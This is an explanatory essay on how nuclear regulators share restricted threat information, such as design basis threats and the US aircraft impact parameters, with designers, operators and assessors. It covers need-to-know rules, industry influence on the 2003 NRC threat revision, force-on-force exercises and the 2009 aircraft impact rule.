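# Assessing designs against threat information that designers may not see

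## Restricted threat models and the people who handle them

A restricted threat model is a document that describes an attack or hazard a design must withstand, and that only some people may read. The best-developed examples come from civil nuclear power. A government works out how many attackers a reactor site must be able to hold off, what weapons and explosives they might carry, and whether an employee might be helping them. It then limits by law who may see this description. The engineers who design the site's walls, doors and control systems need the information to know what they are protecting against, but it would also show an attacker what equipment to bring. Lock makers and software developers can face the same problem when someone else holds the description of the danger.

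Suppose a museum wants a strongroom door that will hold out against burglars for ten minutes. The police keep a secret list of twelve tools that burglars use or may soon use. Eleven of them are common knowledge in the trade. The twelfth is a new kind of cutter that the police know about only from an informant.

### Four roles

The police in this story are the threat custodian, the body that writes the restricted threat model and decides who may read it. A test laboratory is the assessor, which judges the door against the list. The door maker is the design owner, which controls the design, can change it and is responsible for it. The museum is the operator, which will lock the door every night for thirty years and pay for the repairs.

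The custodian, assessor, design owner and operator need different knowledge. The custodian needs the raw reports about burglars and enough understanding of doors to tell which tools are relevant, but it doesn't need the drawings. The assessor needs both the list of tools and the drawings, because its job is to compare them. The design owner must know what to change and by how much. Real arrangements differ most on whether it must also know why. The operator's need is easy to overlook. Museum staff can turn a key without having heard of the new cutter, but someone there must know that the odd steel plate beside the lock matters, so that an electrician doesn't drill through it to run a cable.

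One organisation may fill two of these roles, and nuclear guidance often treats the operator as if it were also the designer. That works when a power company commissions its own fences and alarms, but less well when a vendor, perhaps from another country, sells a finished reactor design and has fixed the wall thickness before any operator has chosen a site.

### Design basis threats and representative threat statements

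In nuclear security, a restricted threat model is usually a design basis threat (DBT), the official statement of the adversary capabilities that a facility's protection must be able to defeat. *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (NSS 10-G (Rev. 1), 2021) explains how to write and use one. It is a guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body whose security guidance many states apply voluntarily. The guide's glossary defines the DBT as the attributes and characteristics of insiders and outsiders who might attempt theft or sabotage, "against which a physical protection system is designed and evaluated".

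The guide includes a blank specimen of such a document. It has rows for the number of attackers, their funding, their willingness to kill and to die, the type and quantity of explosives, the help they have from insiders, and their ability to tamper with the supply chain of computer equipment. The row headings are public, but what a state enters under them is sensitive.

A representative threat statement describes the same sort of people as a design basis threat (DBT), under similar headings, but usually in less detail and without tailoring to a particular site. The important difference is who uses it. A regulator normally gives a DBT to the operator as part of what the IAEA calls a performance-based approach. The operator works with the regulator to turn the DBT into attack scenarios, with likely routes in, the time needed to get through each barrier, and the chance that a sensor detects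 the intruders. The operator designs a system to defeat those scenarios and describes it in a security plan, which the regulator evaluates.

With a representative threat statement, the regulator itself writes the scenarios, designs the protective measures and issues them as detailed rules, "without sharing threat information with the operators". Under this prescriptive approach, the operator learns that it must install a certain barrier but not which attacker the barrier is for. States can also combine the two approaches, for instance by using the DBT for some threats and prescriptive rules for others.

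The IAEA recommends that states consider a DBT for theft of the most sensitive class of nuclear material and for sabotage that could have high radiological consequences, and it suggests prescriptive rules where less is at stake. Operators of more dangerous facilities therefore get to read more of the threat, which may surprise an outsider. The reasoning is that an operator who knows the threat can adapt protection to its own site and spend money on relevant attacks rather than generic ones, while the state gets greater assurance that the protection is sufficient. A DBT also requires more money and skill from both the regulator and the operator, and it means more people hold the secret.

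An operator with the complete DBT still lacks some of the state's threat information. The state takes the main responsibility for responding to attackers above a capability level it sets, and the DBT excludes those attackers. Officials draw the DBT from a wider national threat assessment, a separate document that states typically also protect as sensitive information.

### Clearances, caveats and protected categories

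A clearance is an official decision, made after background checks, that a person may hold classified information up to a stated level. Under the need-to-know principle, that person may still see only the information that an authorised task requires. The IAEA's *Security of Sensitive Information for Nuclear Security* (2025), a draft guide, applies this principle to people, processes and computer systems.

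A caveat is an additional marking that further limits who may read a document. One of the draft's examples, "Not releasable to foreign nationals", can bar an engineer because of nationality alone, even one who has a clearance and a strong reason to read the document. For a reactor vendor with an international workforce, this may matter more than the classification. The IAEA mentions a few ways a state can share protected information with foreign firms: a reciprocal agreement with the firm's home state, controls in the contract, or a requirement that the firm keep a local presence so that national law applies to it.

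Some restricted threat information is unclassified but legally protected. Safeguards Information (SGI) is a US category of such information about nuclear security. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Safeguards Information*, it includes alarm layouts, the size and arrival times of response forces, and the "adversary characteristics document" that goes with the US design basis threat. A reader must ordinarily have an established need to know, undergo an FBI criminal history check and be found trustworthy and reliable. Sensitive Nuclear Information (SNI) is the United Kingdom's category of protected information about civil nuclear security.

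A companion rule in the Code of Federal Regulations requires anyone who "produces, receives, or acquires" SGI to protect it. SGI includes site-specific drawings that substantially show the final physical security system, if the public could not easily discern the system's features. An engineering firm's own drawings can therefore become restricted documents.

In June 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civil reactors, proposed revising its rules on handling SGI and on facility clearances. The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) would also move physical security for reactors away from prescriptive rules and towards performance-based criteria. If the IAEA's account of the two approaches is right, this shift makes it more important for licensees to understand the threat.

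### What the designer receives

Withholding all threat information from designers is one end of a range, and many regimes share at least part of that information.

In the most open arrangement, the door maker reads the list. Its engineers pass a background check, promise in writing to keep the list secret, and then design the door knowing all twelve tools. This gives the best chance of a good door, because the people who understand the hinges can think about the cutter directly. The US rule on aircraft impact, under which reactor designers obtained clearances, is a real example.

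The custodian can also publish an outline of the threat and withhold the detail, as the US does with its design basis threat. *Purpose and scope*, a public section of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires protection against radiological sabotage to account for well-trained attackers who are "willing to kill or be killed", automatic weapons fitted with silencers, inside help, bombs in land vehicles and boats, and cyber attack (some classes of licensee are exempt from parts of this). It does not give the number of attackers or the size of a bomb. Such details belong in restricted documents, including the adversary characteristics document. In the museum's case, the police might tell every door maker to expect portable cutting tools but show the makes and power ratings only to vetted staff.

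If the door maker cannot qualify to read the list, perhaps because it is a foreign company, a cleared contractor can read it instead. This person or firm has permission to see the threat and applies it on behalf of a design owner who does not. The contractor takes the drawings away, works out what the cutter would do to the door, and advises the door maker to thicken the plate beside the lock. British regulators accepted an arrangement of this kind for a Chinese reactor design. The door maker now has a better door but only partly understands it. It cannot easily suggest a cheaper fix, since it does not know what the plate has to stop, and it might unknowingly undo the improvement in the next model. The advice also reveals something about the threat, because a request for more steel beside the lock suggests an attack on the lock. What a designer can infer about the restricted threat from requirements,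 requested changes or test results is called leakage.

Somebody with access to the secret can also turn it into something that can be shared, either a derived requirement or a stand-in. A derived requirement is a specification worked out from the threat for people without access, for example that the plate must resist a stated amount of heat for ten minutes. A stand-in is a harmless substitute for the restricted item, such as an ordinary cutter from a hardware shop that the laboratory judges to be at least as severe as the secret one. Both let the door maker do its own calculations and run its own trials, which is a large advantage over advice from a contractor. However, the result depends on how well the requirement or stand-in represents the threat. If the real cutter shakes the bolts loose as well as heating the plate, and whoever wrote the requirement thought only of heat, the door will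 meet the specification but fail in the burglary, and the door maker has no way of noticing the omission beforehand.

At the closed end, the door maker delivers a door, and the laboratory attacks it in private and reports only whether it passed or failed. This is an undisclosed test, one whose content the laboratory does not tell the designer. It protects the list better than any other arrangement here, but a door maker who submits enough slightly different doors will begin to work out what the laboratory is doing to them. It also helps the least with the design, because after a failure the maker has to guess what is wrong.

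The IAEA acknowledges that withholding crucial design information for confidentiality can also introduce engineering or operability risks. It advises that people responsible for parts of a facility's design and safe operation should know all the sensitive information relevant to their work, if this would reduce the risk of a security event. This advice qualifies the need-to-know principle by treating an engineer's ignorance as a risk to weigh against the risk of a leak.

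### Three reasons for secrecy

People who want to keep a threat from designers can have different worries, and an arrangement that addresses one may do nothing about another.

The most familiar worry is that the description would help an attacker. A burglar with the list knows which tools the door can resist and will look for one that is missing from it. The IAEA gives essentially this reason for protecting the details of a DBT, saying that adversaries who know how effective the security measures need to be can prepare to overcome them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Protection of Safeguards Information* (2008) likewise states that its purpose is to prevent disclosures that might compromise the security of nuclear facilities and materials. On this view the door maker is a possible source of leaks rather than an adversary, so it can read the list if it protects it well enough. Vetting,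 locked cabinets and computers with no outside connection are the natural measures. A derived requirement may need some of the same protection, because a burglar who learns that the plate resists a given heat for ten minutes will bring enough fuel to heat it for longer.

The IAEA treats protecting intelligence sources as a separate reason for guarding national threat assessments, whose exposure could reveal how a state got its information. Often the evidence is more sensitive than the conclusion, so the custodian can do much to protect the source by sharing only the conclusion. The door maker reads that burglars may have a cutter of a certain power, but not how the police found out. This fails when the fact itself points to the source. If only four people have ever seen the cutter, listing it puts the informant in danger, however trustworthy the door maker's staff are. The police could then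 replace the entry with a broader one, such as any portable cutter up to some higher power, and accept that the museum will pay for a heavier door than it needs.

The remaining worry is that designers will build to the test, which even honest ones may do. An honest door maker who has read the list tends to strengthen the door against those twelve tools and save money everywhere else. The door passes, but a thirteenth tool opens it. Vetting doesn't prevent this, because nobody has leaked anything. Having a cleared contractor coach the maker through the list helps little, because the door still ends up fitted to the twelve tools. It helps more to keep the content of the test from everyone who shapes the design, or to write a threat so broad that building to it amounts to good design.

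Nuclear regulators who use a DBT have in effect chosen breadth, since the operator is supposed to design to the document. However, the IAEA warns in its threat guide that systems designed only for currently known threats might not be effective against future ones, and suggests that states consider assuming worse attackers than current intelligence indicates for new facilities. It also tells anyone writing a DBT not to leave out an adversary merely because existing defences would stop it, since an operator might later remove those defences if no attacker in the DBT made them necessary.

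A custodian with all three worries will have some difficulty addressing them together. Full disclosure to a few vetted engineers may be a sensible way to avoid helping burglars, and it gives the museum the best door against the tools on the list, but it is also the surest way to get a door that stops only those tools.

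## Who writes the threat, and how industry influence on it is limited

Companies that must defend against a design basis threat (DBT) have a reason to want a smaller one. Each extra attacker in the DBT means paying more guards, and a bigger bomb means building a barrier further out. But the companies also have information that the people writing the DBT need, such as how much land surrounds a reactor and what a new barrier would cost. Most disputes are therefore about when the companies should give their views, and to whom.

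### From intelligence to a design basis threat

Under the IAEA guide, the responsible authorities first gather reports from intelligence services, police, customs, the armed forces and open sources. They should also consider credible capabilities that no attacker has yet demonstrated. Operators can contribute at this stage, especially on computer attacks, and their incident reports are part of the evidence. Analysts then judge how far to trust each item, considering its source's trustworthiness and technical expertise, and write up the result as the national threat assessment.

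Officials draft the DBT from that assessment and begin by screening adversaries. They list the targets where an attack could have unacceptable radiological consequences, then ask which adversaries could carry out such an attack and might want to. They may drop the others, but they should record why and reconsider if new information undercuts the reason. The IAEA urges caution about dropping a highly capable group only because it seems uninterested.

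Next they sort the remaining adversaries into types and gather the attributes of each. The IAEA advises against combining the largest group from one report, the heaviest weapon from another and the best-placed insider from a third, because the attributes should be ones that could realistically occur together in a single adversary.

Officials then take policy into account. They may raise the assumed capabilities to allow for gaps in the intelligence, or to keep defences adequate as the threat grows. They may also lower them after weighing the cost of protection against the facility's benefit to society and the damage an attack could do. This comparison can include other hazards, such as chemicals or explosives, that could cause similar harm. The IAEA thus allows cost to influence a DBT at this stage of the process.

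The officials then tailor the result to particular facilities to account for location, access, design features and local threats. Operators can point out threats specific to their sites. If the regulator asks, they also estimate how adopting a proposed threat would affect their costs, operations and safety. Other authorities and "affected parties" comment on the draft before the lead authority makes the final decision. The IAEA suggests reviewing the DBT regularly, for example every 12 to 18 months, and an operator may propose a review at other times.

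Operators can therefore contribute during collection, tailoring, final comment and review, but the IAEA describes no specific part for them in screening or collation. It gives no separate role to a designer who is not also the operator, so a reactor vendor would have to contribute through an operator or qualify as an affected party.

### The 2003 revision in the United States

The NRC rewrote its reactor DBT after the attacks of September 2001, and because it was in a hurry, it did the analysis and the consultation at the same time. The fullest public account is *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

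The NRC gathers no intelligence itself. Its Threat Assessment Section reads other agencies' reports and screens each weapon or tactic they describe. The staff ask what kind of group has used it, whether that happened in a stable country or a war zone, how easily others could obtain it, and whether the target was as well guarded as a reactor. In January 2003, NRC staff sent a draft DBT to the nuclear industry, other federal agencies and state governments. The threat staff received comments on the draft while they were still analysing intelligence. In April they sent their recommendations to the commissioners, who head the agency and decide by majority vote.

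The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade body, objected to several items. It thought a vehicle bomb of the proposed size improbable and likely to attract police attention. It also pointed out that some sites lacked the land to place barriers far enough away, and that one of the listed weapons would make the plants' existing ballistic shielding obsolete. Another weapon would cost $1 million to $7 million per site to defend against, plus up to $2 million a year. NEI put the cost of defending against a violent insider at $2 million to $8 million per site for equipment and $5 million a year for staff. It argued too that some of these capabilities belonged to an "enemy of the United States", which a 1967 regulation excuses plants from defending against. (NRC officials told GAO that the regulation's authors had Cuba in mind.)

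| Element | Staff recommendation, April 2003 | Commissioners' decision |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | An increase, to within the range of most known terrorist cells | Accepted |
| Vehicle bomb | An increase, but only to the size NEI had proposed, below the January draft | Accepted, though one commissioner wanted the larger bomb |
| Weapons | A longer list, without several weapons that NEI had opposed | Removed two more |
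| Insider | Active or passive | Accepted, with a provision that employee screening can make an active insider less likely |
| Weight carried per attacker | A limit that allows for speed of movement | Lowered the limit |

The staff had good evidence for the two weapons that the commissioners removed. One had been found in weapons caches inside the United States, and the other appeared in captured terrorist training videos. The memorandum recording the decision gave no reason for removing them. In written comments on their votes, one commissioner described the weapons as characteristic of an enemy of the United States. Another accepted that the threat had increased but asked whether private guards could reasonably be expected to meet it.

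GAO considered the overall process logical and well defined. However, it found that the threat staff had made changes the industry wanted "even though the intelligence information had not changed". NRC officials attributed the changes to further analysis and to the reasonableness of the defensive measures. GAO did not claim to know the staff's motives, and its criticism was that the process created the opportunity for industry influence and the appearance of it. Brian, in *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security*, went further and told Congress that the report detailed "inappropriate influence" by the industry. (POGO is the Project on Government Oversight, an independent watchdog group.)

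A comparison in the same review gives that suspicion some support. The Department of Energy, which has its own sites to protect from radiological sabotage, used similar intelligence on the size of terrorist groups, but its DBT included several weapons that the NRC's lacked. NRC staff had considered some of those weapons and then dropped them. The difference suggests that intelligence alone did not determine which weapons the NRC included. It doesn't show that the industry dictated the NRC's list, since the department may simply have been willing to spend more on protecting its own sites.

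GAO recommended that a different NRC office receive feedback from industry and other interested parties, so that threat analysts would not deal with the companies they were writing about. It also wanted the commissioners to adopt explicit criteria for what a private guard force could not reasonably defend against. The NRC replied that it had consulted while still analysing the threat in order to improve security faster after September 2001, and had since returned to completing the analysis first. It rejected any suggestion that it had been arbitrary and argued that detailed criteria could unduly restrict the commissioners' judgement. GAO thought that the change of sequence did not go far enough, because threat assessment is continuous and analysts who meet the industry after finishing one draft are already working on the next.

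In the Energy Policy Act of 2005, Congress told the NRC to write a new DBT rule and to consider, among other things, suicide attacks and large, coordinated teams. The Congressional Research Service (2006) listed the proposed changes, which included attackers entering from several points and a vehicle bomb coordinated with another assault.

GAO later closed both recommendations as implemented. Another NRC branch now evaluates outside comments first, and the threat analysts are not responsible for obtaining feedback until they have given senior management an initial assessment. This does not fully insulate the analysts from industry, but it means they commit to a view before they hear the industry's. The NRC addressed the second recommendation less fully. GAO accepted the NRC's 2007 DBT rule as meeting it because the rule clarified that the "enemy" exemption was aimed at attacks that typically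 only a foreign military could carry out, but nothing GAO cited from the rule settles how much weight cost should have.

### Mock attacks and their independence

In a force-on-force exercise, a mock attacking team with the capabilities in the DBT tries to reach a reactor's vital equipment while the plant's guards try to stop them. Participants fire blanks, and laser gear records the hits. The attackers' objective is a target set, the minimum combination of equipment or operator actions whose loss would probably seriously damage the reactor core or expose spent fuel.

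The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Additional Background on NRC's Force-on-Force Program* describes a procedure that gives the plant a good deal of warning. Inspectors first spend a week on site, studying the defences and writing scenarios. The attackers turn these into detailed missions, which the plant's exercise planners receive so that they can prepare the simulations and the referees' instructions. The plant then has two weeks before the exercise (three from 2027) to challenge anything it considers unrealistic or outside the DBT. The guards are not supposed to learn the plan.

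Plant staff sometimes learned details of the mock attacks beforehand. GAO found in 2006 that plants had 8 to 12 weeks' notice of the inspection date and that attacks typically began soon after the agreed window opened. During one safety walk before an exercise, a plant employee made gestures that might have revealed the targets. At another inspection, guards could watch the attackers take up their starting positions.

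GAO also saw guards act on their knowledge of the DBT. In two scenarios at one plant, guards left their outer posts once they had accounted for as many attackers as the DBT specified. Those posts covered a breach in the perimeter, so one more intruder might have walked through. The guards were defending only against the specified number of attackers, much as the museum door stops only the tools on the list. The plant told GAO that it spent $37 million on improvements over the next six months, and it performed adequately when the NRC repeated the inspection.

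The attackers usually come from the industry too. NEI manages one team and the power companies Entergy and NextEra manage another, while NRC inspectors and advisers from US Special Operations Command monitor them. The arrangement caused a public dispute in 2004, when NEI gave the contract for the attacking team to Wackenhut, a security company that also supplied guards to about half of the country's nuclear power sites. Wackenhut's attackers would often face its own guards, and the company might lose a customer if those guards performed badly. The NRC limited what a biased team could do by controlling the scenarios and the judging, but it could not prevent attackers from holding back slightly, for example by running slower.

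Since 2005, US law has required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to "mitigate any potential conflict of interest" that could influence an exercise, to the extent it finds necessary and appropriate. The NRC identifies three main safeguards: an attacking force independent of the plant, standardised laser equipment that the NRC provides, and scenarios that NRC staff write with little involvement from the plant. It uses none of these when it observes exercises that plants conduct themselves.

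The latest published results cover 2025, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) carried out 18 inspections, one of them at a fuel facility rather than a power plant, and completed 33 exercises. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* rates 30 exercises as effective, one as marginal and two as ineffective. "Effective" means that the guards protected the chosen target set in that scenario. The plants knew when to expect an exercise, so the figures probably overstate how well they would perform against a surprise attack, although the artificial conditions of an exercise can also make guards look worse than they are.

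### The changes of 2025 and 2026

The NRC cut the number of exercises it leads from three per inspection to two in 2014, and to one per three-year cycle in January 2026. It supplements that one by observing an exercise that the plant runs. In July 2025 NEI had asked the NRC to stop leading exercises at operating plants altogether. As a fallback, NEI proposed that the NRC set the main parameters and approve the result while the plant wrote the detailed scenario.

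The NRC's staff partly agreed. In *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program*, King (2026), the NRC's executive director for operations, proposed that the NRC go back to leading two exercises, because a single one can end quickly or test only a narrow line of attack. He also proposed letting plants develop scenarios after the NRC had chosen the targets, attack routes and DBT attributes. He would drop the labels "effective" and "ineffective", which he argued had encouraged a "win or lose" mindset and disputes over scenarios. A failed exercise would no longer count as an inspection finding in itself. King acknowledged that the changes might raise concerns about independence and make plants seem less accountable.

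The commissioners accepted the larger role for plants and the new way of describing outcomes, but kept the NRC to one exercise of its own. They also went beyond the staff's proposal. *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026) records that once the current cycle ends, the NRC will only observe a single exercise conducted by the plant. *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (Nuclear News, 2026) describes the decision as a phase-out of NRC-led drills by 2028. The staff must present a transition plan by June of that year and look for unintended consequences of no longer using NRC-provided laser gear and attacking teams.

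The three safeguards against conflicts of interest will all end at the same time unless that plan replaces them. The timing is odd, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also reports that exercises still reveal weaknesses that are hard to see in written security plans. The commissioners told staff to adjust oversight promptly if performance declines significantly, but staff will have to detect any decline using exercises that the plants themselves run.

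### Whether to keep industry away from the threat

There is a good case for consulting plants despite the suspicion of industry influence, because threat analysts can't tell from intelligence reports whether a site has room for another barrier, or whether a new weapon defeats the shielding already installed. The NRC's own staff used this kind of information about plants when they set the size of a waterborne bomb, because they judged that a larger one would do little more damage to a plant's water intake. A DBT written without it might require defences that some sites can't build, or spending that would reduce risk more elsewhere.

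But an attack is no less likely because defending against it is impractical. In 2003 the lack of land at some sites became one of the arguments for assuming a smaller bomb at every site. One commissioner suggested keeping the larger bomb in the DBT and exempting the sites without enough land, which would have to protect against a smaller one. This would have left a record of which plants fell short of the threat, so that the government could decide whether to cover the difference. If officials lower the threat instead, a plant can comply fully while the gap goes unrecorded, and few outsiders can notice it because the DBT is secret.

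GAO's approach addresses most of the concern about industry influence. Analysts write down what attackers can do, a different office collects the industry's objections, and the commissioners weigh the two. The plants still contribute what they know. The commissioners' decision is the weak point because cost can properly override intelligence there, so it is important that they record their reasons. The formal decision gave no reasons for the removal of the two weapons in 2003.

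Industry can also influence how much of the finished DBT a plant's guards face in exercises. King told the commissioners that staff would evaluate an industry-developed scoring method that limits how many DBT attributes an exercise may include. The stated aim is to keep scenarios reasonable for a private security force, and the same consideration led to the removal of weapons from the DBT in 2003. Some limit is arguably fair, since an exercise that combines every attribute in one attack may be as unrealistic as the composite adversary the IAEA warns against, and the Department of Energy already uses a similar scoring system. But a low limit could mean that guards never practise against much of the DBT, even though the DBT itself is unchanged. The NRC's staff must approve the method before anyone uses it, and their review now matters about as much as the drafting of the DBT.

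## Cleared designers and the US aircraft impact rule

The US design basis threat (DBT) leaves out attacks with aircraft. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Consideration of Aircraft Impacts for New Nuclear Power Reactors* (2009) explains that private guards with legally available weapons cannot reasonably be expected to stop an airliner, and that such an attack falls under the exemption for enemies of the United States. But thickening a wall or putting backup pumps at opposite ends of a building can make a crash much less dangerous. The reactor's designer makes these choices, often before any operator has chosen a site. In 2007 the NRC therefore began giving designers a restricted description of the crash, and in 2009 it required them to design for it. Their engineers obtained access to Safeguards Information (SGI), which is unclassified, rather than a clearance for classified material.

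In February 2002 the NRC had already ordered operating plants to prepare for large fires and explosions from any cause, including an aircraft crash, mostly through actions that plant staff would take afterwards. In 2006 the NRC's staff proposed a much broader requirement for new reactors. Designers would have to analyse which combinations of equipment an attacker might destroy and find design features to protect them against the DBT. The commissioners rejected this proposal in April 2007 and asked instead for a requirement on aircraft impacts, so that designers would adopt practical measures early.

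### What designers must show

The requirement, known by its number in the Code of Federal Regulations as 10 CFR 50.150, covers reactor designs and new plants that the NRC approves after July 13, 2009. The designer must assess what a large commercial aircraft would do to that particular design. It must then use realistic analyses to show that, with reduced use of operator action, the design meets both of these criteria:

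- criterion (i), for the reactor: the core "remains cooled, or the containment remains intact"; and
- criterion (ii), for used fuel: "spent fuel cooling or spent fuel pool integrity is maintained".

The containment is the sealed structure around the reactor that holds in radioactive material, and the spent fuel pool is the tank of water that cools used fuel. A design can meet each criterion in either of two ways, so one whose core lost cooling would still pass if the containment held. The designer must still consider how the crash would affect all four functions. "Reduced" operator action means less than at existing plants, and the NRC judges this for the whole set of features rather than for each one.

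The criteria came from industry. The NRC's 2007 proposal asked designers only to limit the effects of a crash "to the extent practicable", and it invited comments on adding a limit on radiation doses to the public. According to the NRC's *Analysis of Public Comments on Consideration of Aircraft Impacts*, the trade body NEI and the law firm Morgan Lewis objected that such dose limits were a standard for design basis events. NEI suggested the two functional criteria instead. The NRC's staff still preferred a test of practicality, but the commissioners adopted NEI's criteria and made them binding. This requirement is firmer than the one the staff recommended, because a designer cannot argue that meeting the criteria is impractical.

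To assess the damage, the designer models how the structure deforms and breaks, how the shock travels through the building and shakes equipment, and where the aircraft's fuel spreads and burns. The designer then determines whether enough equipment, power supplies and cables would survive to perform the required functions. An existing wall may be sufficient. If not, the designer can strengthen it, add another, or separate duplicate systems so that one crash cannot destroy both. The NRC also expects designers to consider emergency responders. If a hose connection near a vulnerable room would let them control a fire, the designer should consider including one, because an operator may be unable to add it later.

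### Why the aircraft is beyond the design basis

A plant must withstand a design basis event under conservative assumptions, using equipment that meets special requirements for quality and testing. The NRC treats an airliner impact as a beyond-design-basis event, so designers can use realistic assumptions and count on ordinary equipment as well as safety equipment. Features they add solely to address the impact need not meet the special requirements.

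The NRC did not make aircraft impact a design basis event because it had already concluded that existing designs, combined with the plans for fires and explosions, met the Atomic Energy Act's standard of adequate protection. The aircraft requirement was an enhancement beyond that standard. The NRC had taken a similar position on severe accidents in 1985, when it asked for better performance from new designs without declaring the old ones unsafe. Making aircraft impact a design basis event would have been hard to reconcile with the NRC's conclusion, since the plants already running would presumably have had to withstand it too.

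This classification also affected how the NRC chose the aircraft. The public rule describes a large commercial aircraft of the kind used for long domestic flights, with a typical fuel load. The impact speed and angle must reflect how well both experienced and inexperienced pilots could control such an aircraft at low altitude. The exact values are SGI. They include a loading function, which gives the force of the impact at each moment. Structural engineers can apply this function directly to their model of a wall.

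To choose the values, the NRC drew on the attacks of September 2001, discussions with other US agencies and foreign governments, and a study of the commercial fleet. It then decided that the values would "not be linked to threat assessments or to any evolution of aircraft design". Only the commissioners can approve a change. A designer that has met the requirement doesn't have to repeat the assessment when it renews its design certification, which is the NRC's approval of a standard design that many plants can use.

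This gives designers a threat they can design against. A certification initially lasts 15 years, and the plants built under it last much longer. Guards can retrain when a DBT changes, but rebuilding a containment because airliners have become heavier would be extremely expensive. Before the commissioners made the criteria binding, the NRC's own evaluations had also given them some idea of what new designs could withstand. The drawback is that the threat can grow while the requirement stays the same. If the police in the museum example permanently fixed the power of the secret cutter, the door maker could finish its door, but the museum would need some other way to learn that burglars had bought a better cutter.

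### How the parameters reached the designers

Borchardt and Cyr (2008) told the commissioners in *Final Rule—Consideration of Aircraft Impacts for New Nuclear Power Reactors* that NRC staff gave the restricted parameters to Westinghouse, GE-Hitachi Nuclear Energy, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries and AREVA Nuclear Power between June and December 2007. These were the vendors that had certified designs or were seeking certification. The staff began sharing the parameters before the NRC published its proposed rule in October, and well before any designer was legally required to use them.

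The staff also did their own assessments of the designs and briefed the vendors on the results. By October 2008 they had briefed Westinghouse, GE-Hitachi and AREVA, and were arranging a briefing for Mitsubishi. The briefings supplemented the parameters, which described what would hit the building, by letting a vendor's engineers compare their own calculations with an independent set. The engineers probably also learned what worried the staff most. That could encourage a vendor to fix only those points, but it still had to assess the whole design itself.

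One operator, the South Texas Project Nuclear Operating Company, also took part. It wanted to build two reactors to an existing GE-Hitachi design, the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, and intended to do the aircraft assessment itself. In April 2008 the NRC's staff briefed the company on their own results for that design, and they later gave it the parameters. Under the final rule, a company that amends another vendor's certified design must supply a substitute for any protected or proprietary information in the original application that it cannot access.

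The staff confirmed that designers did not "need to receive or generate Secret information" for the work. Designers could plausibly have generated it, because a calculation showing which wall fails could be more useful to an attacker than the speed of the aircraft. If the results had been Secret, vendors would have needed clearances and classified facilities to keep their own analysis.

That decision probably also made things easier for foreign vendors. Mitsubishi, a Japanese company, and AREVA, a French one, both received the parameters. The 2009 rule grants access to individuals. A designer's employees and agents may read the guidance if they have a need to know and meet the NRC's requirements for SGI, so foreign ownership of the firm evidently did not in itself prevent access. If the material had been Secret, a caveat against release to foreign nationals could have excluded the engineers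 who understood the design.

The company must also be able to protect the information it receives. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimated that a new applicant would need 120 hours, costing about $13,000, to develop an SGI programme, and would spend $1,200 on a suitable storage container and lock. Assessing the design and incorporating the results would take another 24 staff-months, or about $400,000. On these figures, protecting the information adds little to the expense, between 3 and 4 per cent of the total, provided that the company's engineers can qualify to read it.

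### What the NRC checks

The applicant describes its chosen features and how they meet the criteria in the safety analysis report that accompanies its application. The assessment stays at the applicant's or its contractor's offices, where inspectors can examine it, and is not submitted. The applicant must keep it for as long as the certification or licence lasts. Three industry commenters had asked the NRC to leave the assessment out of the application, and the agency replied that the safety analysis report would generally contain what its reviewers needed.

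Before approving a design, the NRC must conclude that the applicant has described the features adequately and carried out a reasonably formulated assessment. If the description seems incomplete, reviewers can ask for more or read the assessment itself. Otherwise, inspectors examine the assessment independently of the licensing decision, so the NRC could approve a design before they finish. Reviewers may ask whether an analysis fits known data and physics and uses professionally accepted methods, but they can't reject it merely because a more accurate method exists.

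The same division limits outside challenges. Opponents of a plant cannot argue at a licensing hearing that the assessment is inadequate, though they can petition the NRC to take enforcement action or to change a certified design. They would usually have to petition without seeing the protected parts of the analysis.

Inspectors check that the analyses are realistic and the assessment suitable. They also review problems that came up during the analysis and what the company did to correct them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Aircraft Impact Assessment (AIA) Inspections* lists reports from ten separate years between 2010 and 2025, and warns in capital letters that the inspections were limited in scope and do not constitute an endorsement of any applicant's overall assessment. Inspectors therefore check how the company did its work, but do not independently judge whether the building would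 survive. For the designs current in 2007 and 2008, assessments by the NRC's own staff came closer to such a judgment.

The two reactors that Georgia Power added to its Vogtle plant are the most prominent example of the aircraft rule's practical effects. *Nuclear Power Regulators Scrap Rule Saying New Reactors Must Withstand 9/11-Style Plane* (2026), an opinion article in Reason, relays a claim by Rod Adams, a venture capital investor, that the rule led to three new iterations of the design, numerous changes to the reactor's structure and more than two years of work before the NRC let the project proceed.

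Some redesign is plausible, since Westinghouse had submitted an amendment to the same design, the AP1000, that it believed would comply. But the article doesn't identify any structural change or separate the effect of the aircraft rule from other causes of the delay. It also argues that the rule made nobody safer, partly because the NRC considered it unnecessary for adequate protection. That doesn't follow, because a requirement can improve a design that was already acceptable. In 2009 the NRC concluded that applying the rule to older certified designs at renewal would substantially increase protection.

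### Objections to the 2009 rule

The NRC received 32 comment letters on its proposal. All but one commenter favoured requiring aircraft assessments, but none supported the rule exactly as proposed.

Some commenters wanted the rule to cover operating reactors, but the NRC answered that these plants already had adequate protection. Commenters also objected that the proposal exempted four previously certified designs that companies might still build. The NRC changed its position on these designs, and the final rule requires anyone using one for a new plant to meet the aircraft criteria unless the vendor has already amended the design to comply.

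Some commenters thought that an aircraft crash should be a design basis event, while others questioned whether the NRC could legally require designers to consider what amounted to an enemy attack. The NRC kept the requirement and continued to treat a crash as a beyond-design-basis event.

Commenters disagreed about how much the NRC should disclose. One said that withholding the detailed parameters prevented meaningful involvement by the public and by experts in industry and universities, and that the relevant details of the September 2001 aircraft were already in published government documents. Others wanted the rule to omit aircraft characteristics and applications to omit details of protective features. The NRC kept the general description public and the detailed values restricted. It noted that many people had commented on the aircraft characteristics, and that only one had said the available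 information prevented or seriously impeded comment.

That reply shows that people could discuss whether to have a rule, but it doesn't answer the objection about expertise. An outside engineer still could not tell whether the NRC had chosen too low a speed or a misleading loading function. The vendors could tell, but they were unlikely to complain that the secret threat was too easy to design against.

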